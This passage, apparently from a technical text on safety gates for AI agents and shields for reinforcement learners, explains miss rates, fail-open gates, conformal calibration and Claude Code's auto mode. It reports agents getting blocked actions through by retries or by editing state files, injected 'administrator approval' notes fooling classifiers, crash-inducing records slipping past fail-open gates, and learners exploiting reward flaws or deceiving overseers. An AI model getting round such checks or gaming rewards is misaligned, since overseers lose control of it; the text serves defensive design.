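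Escalation to a person makes sense when the gate lacks a fact that somebody can find out, such as whether a medical certificate is genuine. An approval, like a payment confirmation, should cover only one action. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) ties each approval to the exact bytes of the command and allows it to be used only once. FORGE's airline rules are looser, accepting a customer's "yes" from anywhere in the earlier messages without tying it to a particular reservation.

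### What to tell the agent after a refusal

An agent that learns why the gate refused a call has a better chance of finding a permitted alternative. FORGE returns the reason and often suggests a next step. The agent completed the task in 52 of the 68 airline runs in which FORGE refused at least one call. But explanations don't always help. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the same gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five times.

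The harness should therefore limit the number of attempts. JevAct, the system in *Think Before You Act* (2026), combines exact checks with a model's judgement. It sends a flagged change back to the agent up to twice, then carries out the next proposal without checking it. This prevents a mistaken judgement from blocking the agent forever, but an agent that proposes the same forbidden change three times will succeed, even if the check that flagged it was exact. For an exact rule, the harness should respond to the last failed attempt with a harmless error, as Agent-C does, or pass the case to a person.

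Girrens and Wang's system never returns a refusal to the planning model, to keep the model from revising an unsafe plan until it passes. This precaution is most useful when a check can be wrong, because repeated attempts may find its mistakes. It matters less for a correct exact rule, which blocks a forbidden action however often the agent proposes it.

An explanation can also reveal too much. If the gate returns a message that the booking belongs to another passenger, the agent may repeat this to a stranger who was guessing booking numbers. The message should contain only facts the customer is entitled to know.

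### When the gate itself breaks down

A gate can crash, time out or lose its connection to the database. A fail-open gate then allows the action, and a fail-closed gate blocks it.

The airline gates were fail-open, so if a gate crashed, the harness recorded the error and carried out the agent's call. Reddy and colleagues chose this so that bugs in the gates wouldn't cause more wrong blocks, which is reasonable in an experiment on whether the rules help. But it weakens the guarantee because, in the notation above, *e(o, s)* = *o* whenever the gate crashes, even if *o* is forbidden. For example, if a reservation has no booking date and the gate crashes when calculating the booking's age, the cancellation goes through. Anyone who learns which records cause a crash can bypass the rule.

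A fail-open gate therefore enforces a limit only if it never breaks down, which is hard to establish without a proof about its software. The cancellation gate's perfect score doesn't show that it never breaks down, because the audit covered the calls it blocked and not any that went through after a crash.

Girrens and Wang's system fails closed, ending the user's request if any stage fails. Agent-C also blocks a call when its logic solver runs out of time, because it releases only calls that the solver has found compliant.

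The choice can vary by action, depending on whether wrongly blocking it or wrongly approving it would do more harm. An airline might choose as follows.

| Action | If the gate breaks down | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel a reservation | Block | Somebody else may buy the seat before anyone notices |
| Pay a refund | Block and pass to an employee | The money may be hard to recover |
| Show a passenger's details | Block | Nobody can undo a disclosure |
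| Look up a timetable | Allow | The information is public and nothing changes |
| Transfer the customer to an employee | Allow | A block would leave the customer without help |

When a fail-closed gate breaks down, the agent can't work, and managers may be tempted to switch the gate off. The airline can reduce this pressure by keeping employees available to handle urgent cancellations while engineers repair the gate.

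## Using learned checks and human approval when no exact rule exists

The airline's cancellation gate could look up almost every fact its rule depended on, but no lookup can determine whether an email contains private information or whether a deletion is destructive. Deleting a folder is routine if it holds temporary files that the agent made an hour ago but disastrous if it holds the only copy of a customer's photographs, and the command may be identical in both cases.

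Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a software project). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. A ban on all deletions would prevent both mistakes, but it would also block every deletion that users want.

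Rules about content have the same problem. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), a study of the security rules that developers write for Claude Code, gives the example "never commit secrets". A permission pattern can match a command or a file path, but it doesn't check what the agent is committing.

When no exact rule can express a limit, the gate has to rely on a trained model or a person. The agent can't remove this check if engineers place it outside the agent and on every route to the action, as they would an exact check. But the verdict can be wrong, so the designer needs to know how often it wrongly allows an action and how often it wrongly blocks one.

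### Misses and false blocks

The **miss rate** is the share of forbidden actions that a check allows. The **false-block rate** is the share of permitted actions that it blocks. Many learned checks give each action a danger score *s*, and the gate blocks the action if *s* reaches a threshold *θ*. Then

miss rate = Pr(*s* < *θ*, given that the action is forbidden),

false-block rate = Pr(*s* ≥ *θ*, given that the action is permitted).

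Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false blocks. Plotting one rate against the other for every threshold gives a trade-off curve, which runs from blocking everything to allowing everything. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, to show that there is a best possible curve for any given information about an action. No model or combination of models can beat that curve without more information.

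The miss rate is a share of dangerous actions and the false-block rate is a share of harmless ones, which makes them easy to misread together. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and the check has a miss rate of 17% and a false-block rate of 0.4%. It stops about 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, so about five out of six blocks are false alarms.

False alarms also add up when a gate applies many rules. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested fast models that estimate the probability that an action breaks each of 23 rules. With one-sentence rules, a model called Jev 1.14 detected 89.3% of violations and raised a false alarm on 2.5% of the individual checks, but it interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions because one false alarm among the 23 checks is enough to interrupt an action. When the rules included examples and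 counterexamples, detection rose to 98.2% and interruptions fell to 4.8%. Both errors could fall because the model had more information about where each limit lay. Beno's company sells a gate of this kind, and AI models wrote and labelled the test cases, so results on real work may be worse.

### Vague limits and unstated ones

Some apparent errors of judgement happen because nobody told the checker what the limit was. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic approval built into Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, without saying whose files. The benchmark permitted deleting only the user's own files, but the checker approved the agent's proposal to delete a colleague's.

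On such deliberately ambiguous requests, the three checkers approved 54–93% of the out-of-scope actions. For 132 of the 143 actions, neither the request nor anything the agent had read contained the rule that made them out of scope. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the limits and resubmitted the same actions. Miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false-block rates fell to 2% or 3%.

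Codex and Qwen Code missed at least as many actions with stronger models. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer whenever a case needed careful reasoning, and the harness treats a refusal as a block. False blocks rose from 23 to 134 in a separate set of 224 authorised actions.

One of the added sentences limited deletion to files in the development area that belonged to a certain user and a certain project. A program could enforce that limit exactly if it could look up each file's area, user and project. Before tuning a learned check, designers should therefore find out whether the limit is vague or just hasn't been written down.

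An exact rule can also improve how a gate uses a model's judgement. Codex's checker rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run where the limits were stated, it approved 22 of the 84 out-of-scope actions, although it had rated 16 of those 22 as poorly authorised. A rule that blocked every action with a low authorisation rating would have reduced the wrong approvals to 6, though it might also have blocked more legitimate actions.

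### What conformal calibration guarantees

A designer who has a scoring model still has to choose the threshold. Conformal calibration chooses it from examples, in a way that guarantees an average miss rate. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) developed the general method, and Ray applies it to gates:

1. Collect *n* dangerous actions of the kind the agent will propose, and have the model score them.
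2. Choose a target miss rate *t*.
3. Multiply *n* + 1 by *t* and round down to get a whole number *k*.
4. Set the threshold at the *k*-th lowest score, and block every action that scores at least that much. If *k* is zero, block everything.

With 99 examples and a target of 5%, *k* is 5. If a new dangerous action comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The gate misses the action only if its score is among the lowest five, which has a probability of 5%. This holds even if the model is poor at recognizing dangerous actions.

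For the same reason, the guarantee can be meaningless. The method doesn't limit false blocks, so a useless model can meet the target by blocking nearly everything. Even a good model has to block everything if the target *t* is below 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of dangerous examples. A 5% target therefore needs at least 19 dangerous examples, and a 0.1% target needs at least 999.

Ray had 35 dangerous examples and used half of them at a time for calibration. With a 5% target, all 23 models tested blocked every request. With a 10% target, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the dangerous requests but blocked 78% of the harmless ones.

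A different target can make the guarantee empty in the opposite way. *CORA* (2026), a system for agents that operate phones, limits the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and allowed, for example to 1%. If fewer than 1% of proposed actions are harmful, a gate that allows everything meets that limit.

Even a useful guarantee holds only on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this average is taken over both the calibration examples and the new case. An unlucky set of calibration examples can therefore produce a threshold that misses more attacks than the target allows, and a gate that meets the target overall may miss every instance of a rare kind of attack.

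The guarantee also requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the examples and the new case is equally likely. An attacker can break this condition. When Ray added a short note to the text that the models were scoring, saying that an administrator had given prior approval, miss rates at a fixed threshold rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 models.

### When a block changes the next attempt

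An agent can break the same condition without any attacker. When the gate refuses an action, the agent receives the refusal and tries something else, so its requests change with the gate's decisions, unlike a fixed list of examples. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a denial.

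When a check blocks an action, the agent may try an alternative, which may be safe or may be the same forbidden action in a form that the check misses. If each forbidden attempt had an independent 10% chance of passing the check, an agent that tried five times would have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting at least one through.

Sometimes an agent can get a blocked action past a learned check by repeating the same call, because the check may change its verdict. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a small model that received no explanation when its calls were blocked made 271 blocked calls for only 141 different actions. In three rounds of tests by Yang and colleagues, Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 out-of-scope actions.

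Ray proves that error rates on fixed examples, even combined with records of the agent running without a gate, can't determine how well the gate will work. The proof uses two systems that behave identically until the gate blocks something, after which one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Records made without the gate can't reveal this difference because it appears only after a block.

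Ray ran an agent on the same 389 tasks with and without a gate. A strict gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only when it was present. A more lenient gate prevented 29 attacks but let 22 others succeed that had failed without it, so its net benefit could be due to chance. The only way to find out a gate's net effect is to run the agent with the gate in place.

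*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of an agent whose own behaviour changes. The method requires a version already known to be safe, and uses data from that version to calculate how far a new one may depart from it without exceeding a chosen level of risk.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode combines exact rules, a learned check and human approval. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out the order in which it handles a proposed action:

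1. Claude Code first applies the permission rules that users and administrators have written. A rule can deny the action, allow it or require a person's approval.
2. If no rule applies, it allows read-only actions and edits to files in the working folder, with exceptions such as the agent's own settings.
3. A separate model, the classifier, checks everything else. In the first stage it gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to lean towards blocking. In the second stage it reconsiders whatever it flagged, this time reasoning before it decides.
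4. If the classifier still blocks the action, the agent receives a refusal and looks for another way.
5. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

The exact rules are applied before the classifier, so an overly broad allow rule would let actions skip the classifier. A rule that allows any Python program to run, for example, would allow almost anything. Auto mode therefore suspends the broadest allow rules while it is on.

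The second step can let harmful actions bypass the classifier too. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on deliberately ambiguous requests. Of the actions that changed anything, 36.8% were file edits inside the project. When the expected command for cleaning up files was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing the files that recorded the system's state. Auto mode missed 81% of all out-of-scope actions, and 70% of those the classifier checked.

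The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results, so the agent can't argue for approval and instructions planted in a web page don't reach the classifier directly. But a command to cancel job 4127 doesn't show whose job it is. Yang and colleagues tested several models with the limits stated. Checkers missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations when they didn't receive the tools' results and 4% when they did.

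Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces false blocks about twentyfold but more than doubles the misses. The test included only 52 overreaching actions, so the true miss rate for both stages together could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

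### How well people do the same job

Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, but few people seem to do so. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts are probably harmless. The article also describes an experiment that tested for carelessness directly.

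Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed level.

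Anthropic was measuring its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so a bad approval had no consequences for them. A developer guarding a real database might check commands more carefully. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline within sessions, because the stakes were just as low at the start. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post named after Anthropic's article, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts. He points out, though, that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on prompt injection.

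People did much better in a smaller study. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. The published figures imply that people who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of the actions that overstepped, and that automated review blocked about 54%. Participants probably stayed alert because they had only 18 decisions and more than a third of the actions were improper, whereas a tester who has approved 50 harmless commands has little reason to expect a dangerous one.

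A third group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They received fewer prompts (10.9 on average) but blocked only about 40% of the improper actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the improper actions they were asked about. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated tired reviewers and concluded, consistent with this result, that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter.

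The approval prompt must also show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

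### What a miss rate adds up to

The classifier's 11% miss rate was measured on one set of obviously dangerous commands. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier. Results for auto mode vary widely between tests, partly because the tests used different versions.

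| Test of auto mode | What it had to block | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Real actions beyond what the user authorised | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | Out-of-scope actions after ambiguous requests | 81% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Apollo's synthetic attacks, after the improvements | 7% |
| Yang and colleagues, November 2026 | Out-of-scope actions after ambiguous requests | 54% |
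| Yang and colleagues, November 2026 | The same actions, with the limits stated | 8% |

Even the lower figures add up. For illustration, suppose that an agent proposes 20 dangerous actions over some months, and the check misses each with an independent probability of 11%. On average, 20 × 0.11 = 2.2 of them get through, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 90%.

To bring that chance down to 1%, the miss rate would have to be about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Real errors aren't independent, however. If the check always misses one kind of command, misses may cluster, and an attacker who finds that kind can use it to get past the check every time.

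If a harm is reversible, 2.2 misses may be acceptable in exchange for an agent that rarely has to stop. A learned check shouldn't be the only barrier against irreversible harm, because one miss can cause the entire loss. Anthropic's documentation similarly recommends an exact deny rule when a limit that a user states in conversation needs a hard guarantee. The classifier treats "don't push" as a reason to block, but the message may disappear when Claude Code condenses a long session.

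A second learned check or a human reviewer helps less than multiplying the miss rates would suggest, because it may miss the same things as the first check. In the tester study, the classifier missed 116 commands, and people had refused only 6 of those. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Exact and learned checks combine better. The gate should allow an output *o* only if

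*o* ∈ *P(s)* and the learned check approves *o*,

where *P(s)* is the set of actions that the exact rules permit. A mistake by the learned check then can't let anything outside *P(s)* through. For this to work, a learned approval must never override an exact refusal. If exact rules cover 15 of the 20 dangerous actions, none of those 15 gets through. Of the other five, an average of 0.55 do, and the chance of at least one is 44%.

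For the customer support agent, a learned check would read each email that has passed the exact rule on addresses, look for confidential information and send doubtful cases to an employee. These cases should be rare enough for the employee to read each one properly, and the approval prompt should show the recipient and the passage in question. If 44% is still too high for an irreversible disclosure, the company has to deny the agent access to the confidential files.

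## Shielding systems that learn by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a system through trial and error. At each step, the learner observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going. Training adjusts the learner's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to raise the total reward it can expect. To find out which actions lead to more reward, the learner has to try actions whose effects it hasn't experienced yet, and some of those actions will be harmful. A limit therefore has to hold from the start of training, when the policy is close to random.

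### Penalties and constraints

The obvious way to impose a limit is to subtract points whenever the learner breaks it. Suppose an action gains 10 points but has a 5% chance of breaking a limit, and the penalty for that is 100 points. On average the action is worth

10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5 points,

so a learner with no better option will take it, and will break the limit about once in 20 attempts. A penalty of 1,000 would make this action a bad bet, but an action with the same gain and a 0.5% risk would again be worth 5 points. In general, an action that gains *G* and breaks the limit with probability *p* still pays under a penalty *C* whenever *p* < *G*/*C*. A penalty puts a price on violations, and a learner will pay it when the gain is large enough.

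A constrained Markov decision process keeps the limit separate from the reward. (A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard description of a learner's environment. It lists the states, the actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and the rewards.) Violations add to a second total, the cost, and the learner has to

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ *d*,

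where E stands for the expected value. If each violation costs 1 and the designer allows an expected cost of 0.01 per run, a policy that breaks the limit once in each of 100 runs out of 10,000 is acceptable.

Setting *d* to zero would rule out violations in the finished policy, but the learner usually discovers which actions incur a cost by trying them. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) point out in their survey, *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, that the approach gives no safety guarantee during learning. Many methods also turn the cost back into a penalty and adjust its size during training. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) write in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such methods often work well in practice but can't provably guarantee safety at any given time.

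### How to compute a shield

A shield is a gate that blocks actions that would make a later violation unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff. A gate that blocks only the last metre of the drive doesn't help, because by then the car can't stop. The shield has to rule out every state from which the car can no longer avoid the fall, and it needs a model of the environment to find those states.

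The computation starts from the set *W* of all states that comply with the limit.

1. For each state in *W* and each action, list every state that could come next.
2. Delete from *W* any state in which every action has at least one possible outcome outside *W*.
3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing left to delete.
4. In each remaining state, allow exactly those actions whose every outcome lies in *W*.

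Every surviving state has at least one allowed action, or the procedure would have deleted it. Every allowed action leads to another surviving state, whatever the environment does. A system that starts in *W* therefore never leaves it. This also solves the problem of the car at 120 km/h, which has no equivalent of doing nothing, because a safe action always exists in a surviving state.

Probabilities play no part in this, so an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance counts as much as a likely one. If the limit is a safety property that depends on earlier events, the state must include whatever information about those events is needed to apply the limit.

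### A tank with eight states

Suppose the water in a tank must stay at levels 1 to 4. During each step, the level rises by 1 or 2 if the valve is open and falls by 1 if it is closed. Each command the learner gives sets the valve for the step after the coming one, so the state consists of the current level and the valve position already set for the coming step.

| Level and valve | Next level | Commands the shield allows |
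|---|---|---|
| (1, open) | 2 or 3 | Close |
| (2, open) | 3 or 4 | Close |
| (3, open) | 4 or 5 | None (doomed) |
| (4, open) | 5 or 6 | None (doomed) |
| (1, closed) | 0 | None (doomed) |
| (2, closed) | 1 | Open |
| (3, closed) | 2 | Open or close |
| (4, closed) | 3 | Close |

The first round deletes (1, closed), (3, open) and (4, open). The levels in these states are within the limit, but no command can arrive in time to rule out a violation. A second round deletes nothing, because each of the other five states has a command that leads only to remaining states.

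In (2, closed), for example, the level will fall to 1 whatever the learner does. If it commands "close", the next state is (1, closed) and the tank will run dry. If it commands "open", the next state is (1, open) and the tank refills. A gate that checked only whether the next level was between 1 and 4 would allow both commands.

The learner has a free choice only at (3, closed). Commanding "open" there refills the tank from level 2, while commanding "close" lets it fall to 1 first. If one uses less energy, the learner can find out which by trying both, without the tank ever overflowing or running dry.

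One deletion can also lead to another. If the tank had only levels 1 and 2, the first round would leave just (2, closed). Its next level is 1, and both (1, open) and (1, closed) would already be deleted, so the second round would delete it too. The set *W* would then be empty. No controller could guarantee the limit, and the engineers would need a bigger tank or a faster valve.

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a larger, 100-litre tank, where the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Inflow can reach 2 litres a second, so the shield doesn't let the valve open when the level is above 93 litres. The full computation has 602 states.

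### Removing actions or replacing them

A shield can act before or after the learner's choice. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the learner pick any action and substitutes a safe one if the choice is unsafe. A post-posed shield also works with a finished policy that nobody can retrain, because the policy needs no information about the shield.

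A shield that replaces an unsafe action must select a safe one. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, note that shields commonly pick a safe action at random or use a fixed fallback, ignoring how the choice affects later performance. Their own shield simulates the safe options a few steps ahead to guide the choice. Alshiekh and colleagues instead have the learner rank actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

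The designer must also decide whether to penalize the learner when the shield replaces an unsafe action, or to credit the unsafe action with the reward that the substitute earned. Crediting the unsafe action may lead the learner to prefer it, because the shield always replaces it with a good one. With either method, the final policy may still contain unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

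Alshiekh and colleagues show that a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs still converges behind a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP. This argument holds only if the learner can observe the shield's state and the shield always chooses substitute actions in the same way. Some algorithms lose this guarantee if they treat the substitute as their own choice. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) describes learners that update their policy as if they had sampled every executed action from it, even though the shield had rejected some of their choices. The paper includes each action's probability of being safe in the policy itself, so that the update accounts for it.

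### The first shielded learners

Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the shield from earlier work on control software and tested it in four simulated settings.

In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a set order without hitting a wall or, in one world, a moving opponent. Only unshielded learners ever received negative rewards. An unshielded learner with a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the top score, but the shielded learner and an unshielded learner without the large penalty did.

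A simulated car learning to drive around a block never crashed when it had a shield, and it learned faster than an unshielded car, which was still crashing when the experiment ended. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and the score was about the same as without it. In the water tank, shielded and unshielded learners both found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

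Computing the shields took at most about two seconds, but the problems were small, and the researchers had an exact model of the grid worlds. Learning was faster at least partly because a learner that can't crash doesn't waste time on crashes, and one that submits a ranking of actions can learn about several of them in a single step.

### Allowing a small risk

In many environments, every action has some possible bad outcome, and an ordinary shield would find no safe states at all. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) therefore compares risks instead of forbidding them. Write *r(s, a)* for the lowest achievable probability of a violation after taking action *a* in state *s*, assuming that all later choices are as safe as possible. In a common version, the shield allows *a* if

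*δ* · *r(s, a)* ≤ the lowest risk of any action in *s*,

where *δ* is a number between 0 and 1. With *δ* = 0.5, the shield allows actions with up to twice the lowest available risk. With *δ* = 1, it allows only the safest. At least one action always remains.

Because the shield judges each step separately, it can allow steps that together exceed the limit on total risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent always faces a 10% risk at the end of its route and can first take up to two gambles, each with an immediate 10% risk. The total risk is 19% with one gamble and 27.1% with both. Suppose the limit is 20%. At each gamble, the risk from that point on is 19% if the agent takes only that gamble, and the lowest possible risk is 10%. The shield allows the gamble because 19% is less than double 10%, so the agent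 can take both and exceed the limit.

Heck and colleagues also prove that once a limit permits some risk, no shield can be both safe and minimally restrictive in every environment. An ordinary shield that permits no risk can be both. Suppose an agent has an equal chance of entering either of two rooms, pressing the button in either room always causes an accident, and the limit on the probability of an accident is 50%. A policy that presses the button in only one of the rooms complies, but a policy that presses it in both causes an accident every time. When the agent is about to press the button in the first room, the shield can't observe what it would have done in the second. Blocking the button in either room therefore disturbs a policy that complies, while blocking neither allows the policy that presses both.

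A designer therefore has to decide what the shield should assume about paths the agent did not take. When Heck and colleagues assumed the worst, the shield was safe, but in their experiments it allowed only what an ordinary shield would. When they assumed the best, it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. Their most useful version starts by allowing only the safest actions, then adds choices that the agent proposed if the enlarged set still meets the overall limit. It adds them only between runs, because adding them during a run can break the guarantee. This shield is always safe and much less restrictive than the pessimistic one, but it can need many recorded runs.

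### Computing the shield while the system runs

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of things in the environment that can vary. One earlier probabilistic shield took about six hours to compute on a laptop, although it looked only ten steps ahead. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that avoids most of this work by computing risks during operation, and only for states the agent may reach soon. For instance, while a robot travels down a corridor, the shield works out which turns will be safe at the next crossing.

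They tested the method on a two-player version of the game *Snake*, in which a snake loses if it hits the other snake or its own body. Looking 17 steps ahead took less than a second at worst, but the time grew exponentially with the number of steps. With a 15-step shield, a simple learner never lost a training game by colliding. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield still on, compared with 54 for a learner that had trained and played without one.

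The method has no upper limit on computing time, so it suits only systems that can wait for an answer. It can also allow an action that leads to unavoidable danger beyond the horizon, such as one that is safe for 15 steps but makes a collision on the 20th unavoidable.

### Requiring that something eventually happens

A shield for a safety property can keep a robot away from the walls but can't make it return to its charging station. Returning to the station isn't a safety property, so by Schneider's result a monitor that can only halt the robot can't enforce it. A shield that steers the robot rather than halting it may interfere with a run that would have complied anyway. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) accepts some interference and lets the designer control how much.

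Their method needs a map of which states each action can lead to, but not the probabilities. From the map and the requirement, it identifies three kinds of action, and the shield adjusts their probabilities in the agent's policy. Actions the agent must never take get a probability of zero. Actions it must eventually give up become less likely each time the agent takes them. Actions it must keep taking from time to time become more likely each time the agent passes them up.

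Suppose that at a certain junction the policy turns towards the charger 2% of the time and the other way 98% of the time. After *n* visits without a turn towards the charger, the shield raises the probability of that turn to

(0.02 + *γn*) / (1 + *γn*),

where *γ* sets the strength of enforcement. With *γ* = 0.1, the probability reaches 35% after five visits. The shield also removes any action whose probability falls to a set threshold, say 5%. The other turn would reach that threshold after 186 visits, and the robot would then certainly turn towards the charger. With *γ* = 1, this would take only 19 visits. An operator can change *γ* during operation, for instance when the battery is low.

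Anand and colleagues tested the shield on 383 random grids where a robot had to keep visiting one area while earning rewards in another. With stronger enforcement, the robot visited more often but earned less, and it lost more reward when the two areas were far apart. They didn't compare the shield with earlier ones because the tools weren't available. They also used their shield to direct a simulated lunar lander to its landing pad. The original policy landed safely but not necessarily on the pad, so a shield that only prevented crashes would not have changed where it landed.

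### When the model is wrong

All of a shield's guarantees depend on its model of the environment. Suppose the valve in the eight-state tank occasionally adds 3 levels instead of 1 or 2. In (3, closed), the shield lets the learner command "open", which leads to (2, open). The valve then adds 3 levels and the tank overflows at level 5, even though the shield approved every command and made no error in its computation.

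Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs a model of the environment, and argue that this is unavoidable when the permitted actions depend on the environment's state. Their construction guarantees nothing once the environment does something the model rules out. The shield then allows every action, so it fails open, in the terms used for gates. A designer can add a rule that switches to a fixed cautious action whenever an observation contradicts the model, but nobody can prove that this action is safe without a valid model.

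A more pessimistic model is safer but more restrictive. If the designer assumes an inflow of up to 3 levels, (2, open) also becomes a doomed state. The shield must then allow only "close" in (3, closed), and each of the four remaining states has exactly one allowed command. This keeps the tank safe against the larger inflow but leaves the learner no choice of commands.

A designer who can collect data can use it to decide how pessimistic the model needs to be. A single best estimate can be too optimistic. If a valve has never stuck in 20 trials, the best estimate of its failure rate is zero, but a valve that sticks 14% of the time would also go 20 trials without sticking in about one of every 20 such tests. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore compute a range for each unknown probability, wide enough to contain the true value with high confidence, and build the shield for the worst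 values in those ranges. In their experiments, these shields kept violations within the limit in environments whose probabilities were unknown, while shields built on single estimates could exceed it. Rewards improved as more data narrowed the ranges. The guarantee holds only with the chosen confidence, and even then it permits violations up to a chosen probability. It also covers only the environment that produced the data, so a valve that wears out later can invalidate it.

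Other researchers update the model during operation. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses similar ranges and recomputes the shield as the learner gathers experience. If no action is safe enough, it allows those whose risk is close to the lowest available. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the assumptions about the environment into the specification, monitors whether they hold, and repairs the specification when one fails. The repair preserves the safety rules and the requirements that something eventually happens. However, it can start only after an assumption has failed, which could be when the tank overflows.

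Software can also write the model if the environment is a program. For a physical machine, someone still has to find out what parts such as valves can do. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates a model from a simulated grid world with a single command, computes the shield and applies it during training, so the user never has to read the model.

### How learners respond to being overridden

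A learner may also adapt to the shield. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) analysed what happens when something outside the learner can change its actions. They found that the outcome depends on the learning algorithm.

Many algorithms keep an estimate of how much reward each action will bring in each state. After every step, they update the estimate for the executed action, using the reward just received and the value of the next state. The algorithms differ in how they calculate that value:

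- **Q-learning** assumes that the learner will take the best action in the next state, whether or not an overseer would allow it.
- **Virtual Sarsa** uses the action that the learner's own policy would choose.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the action that is actually carried out, including any override.
- **Evolution strategies** keep no such estimates. They try many versions of the policy and favour those that earn the most in total.

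The first two calculate values as if overrides didn't exist, so the learner has no incentive to avoid them. Empirical Sarsa assigns lower values to states in which an overseer intervenes, so the learner avoids those states. Evolution strategies favour any policy that raises total reward, including one that deceives the overseer.

Langlois and Everitt demonstrated this with a task the agent could do either in a simulation or in reality. The agent earned 0 points for honest work in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earned it 1 more in either place. If the agent chose reality, an overseer first tested its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the overseer aborted the real task and the agent lost 3 points.

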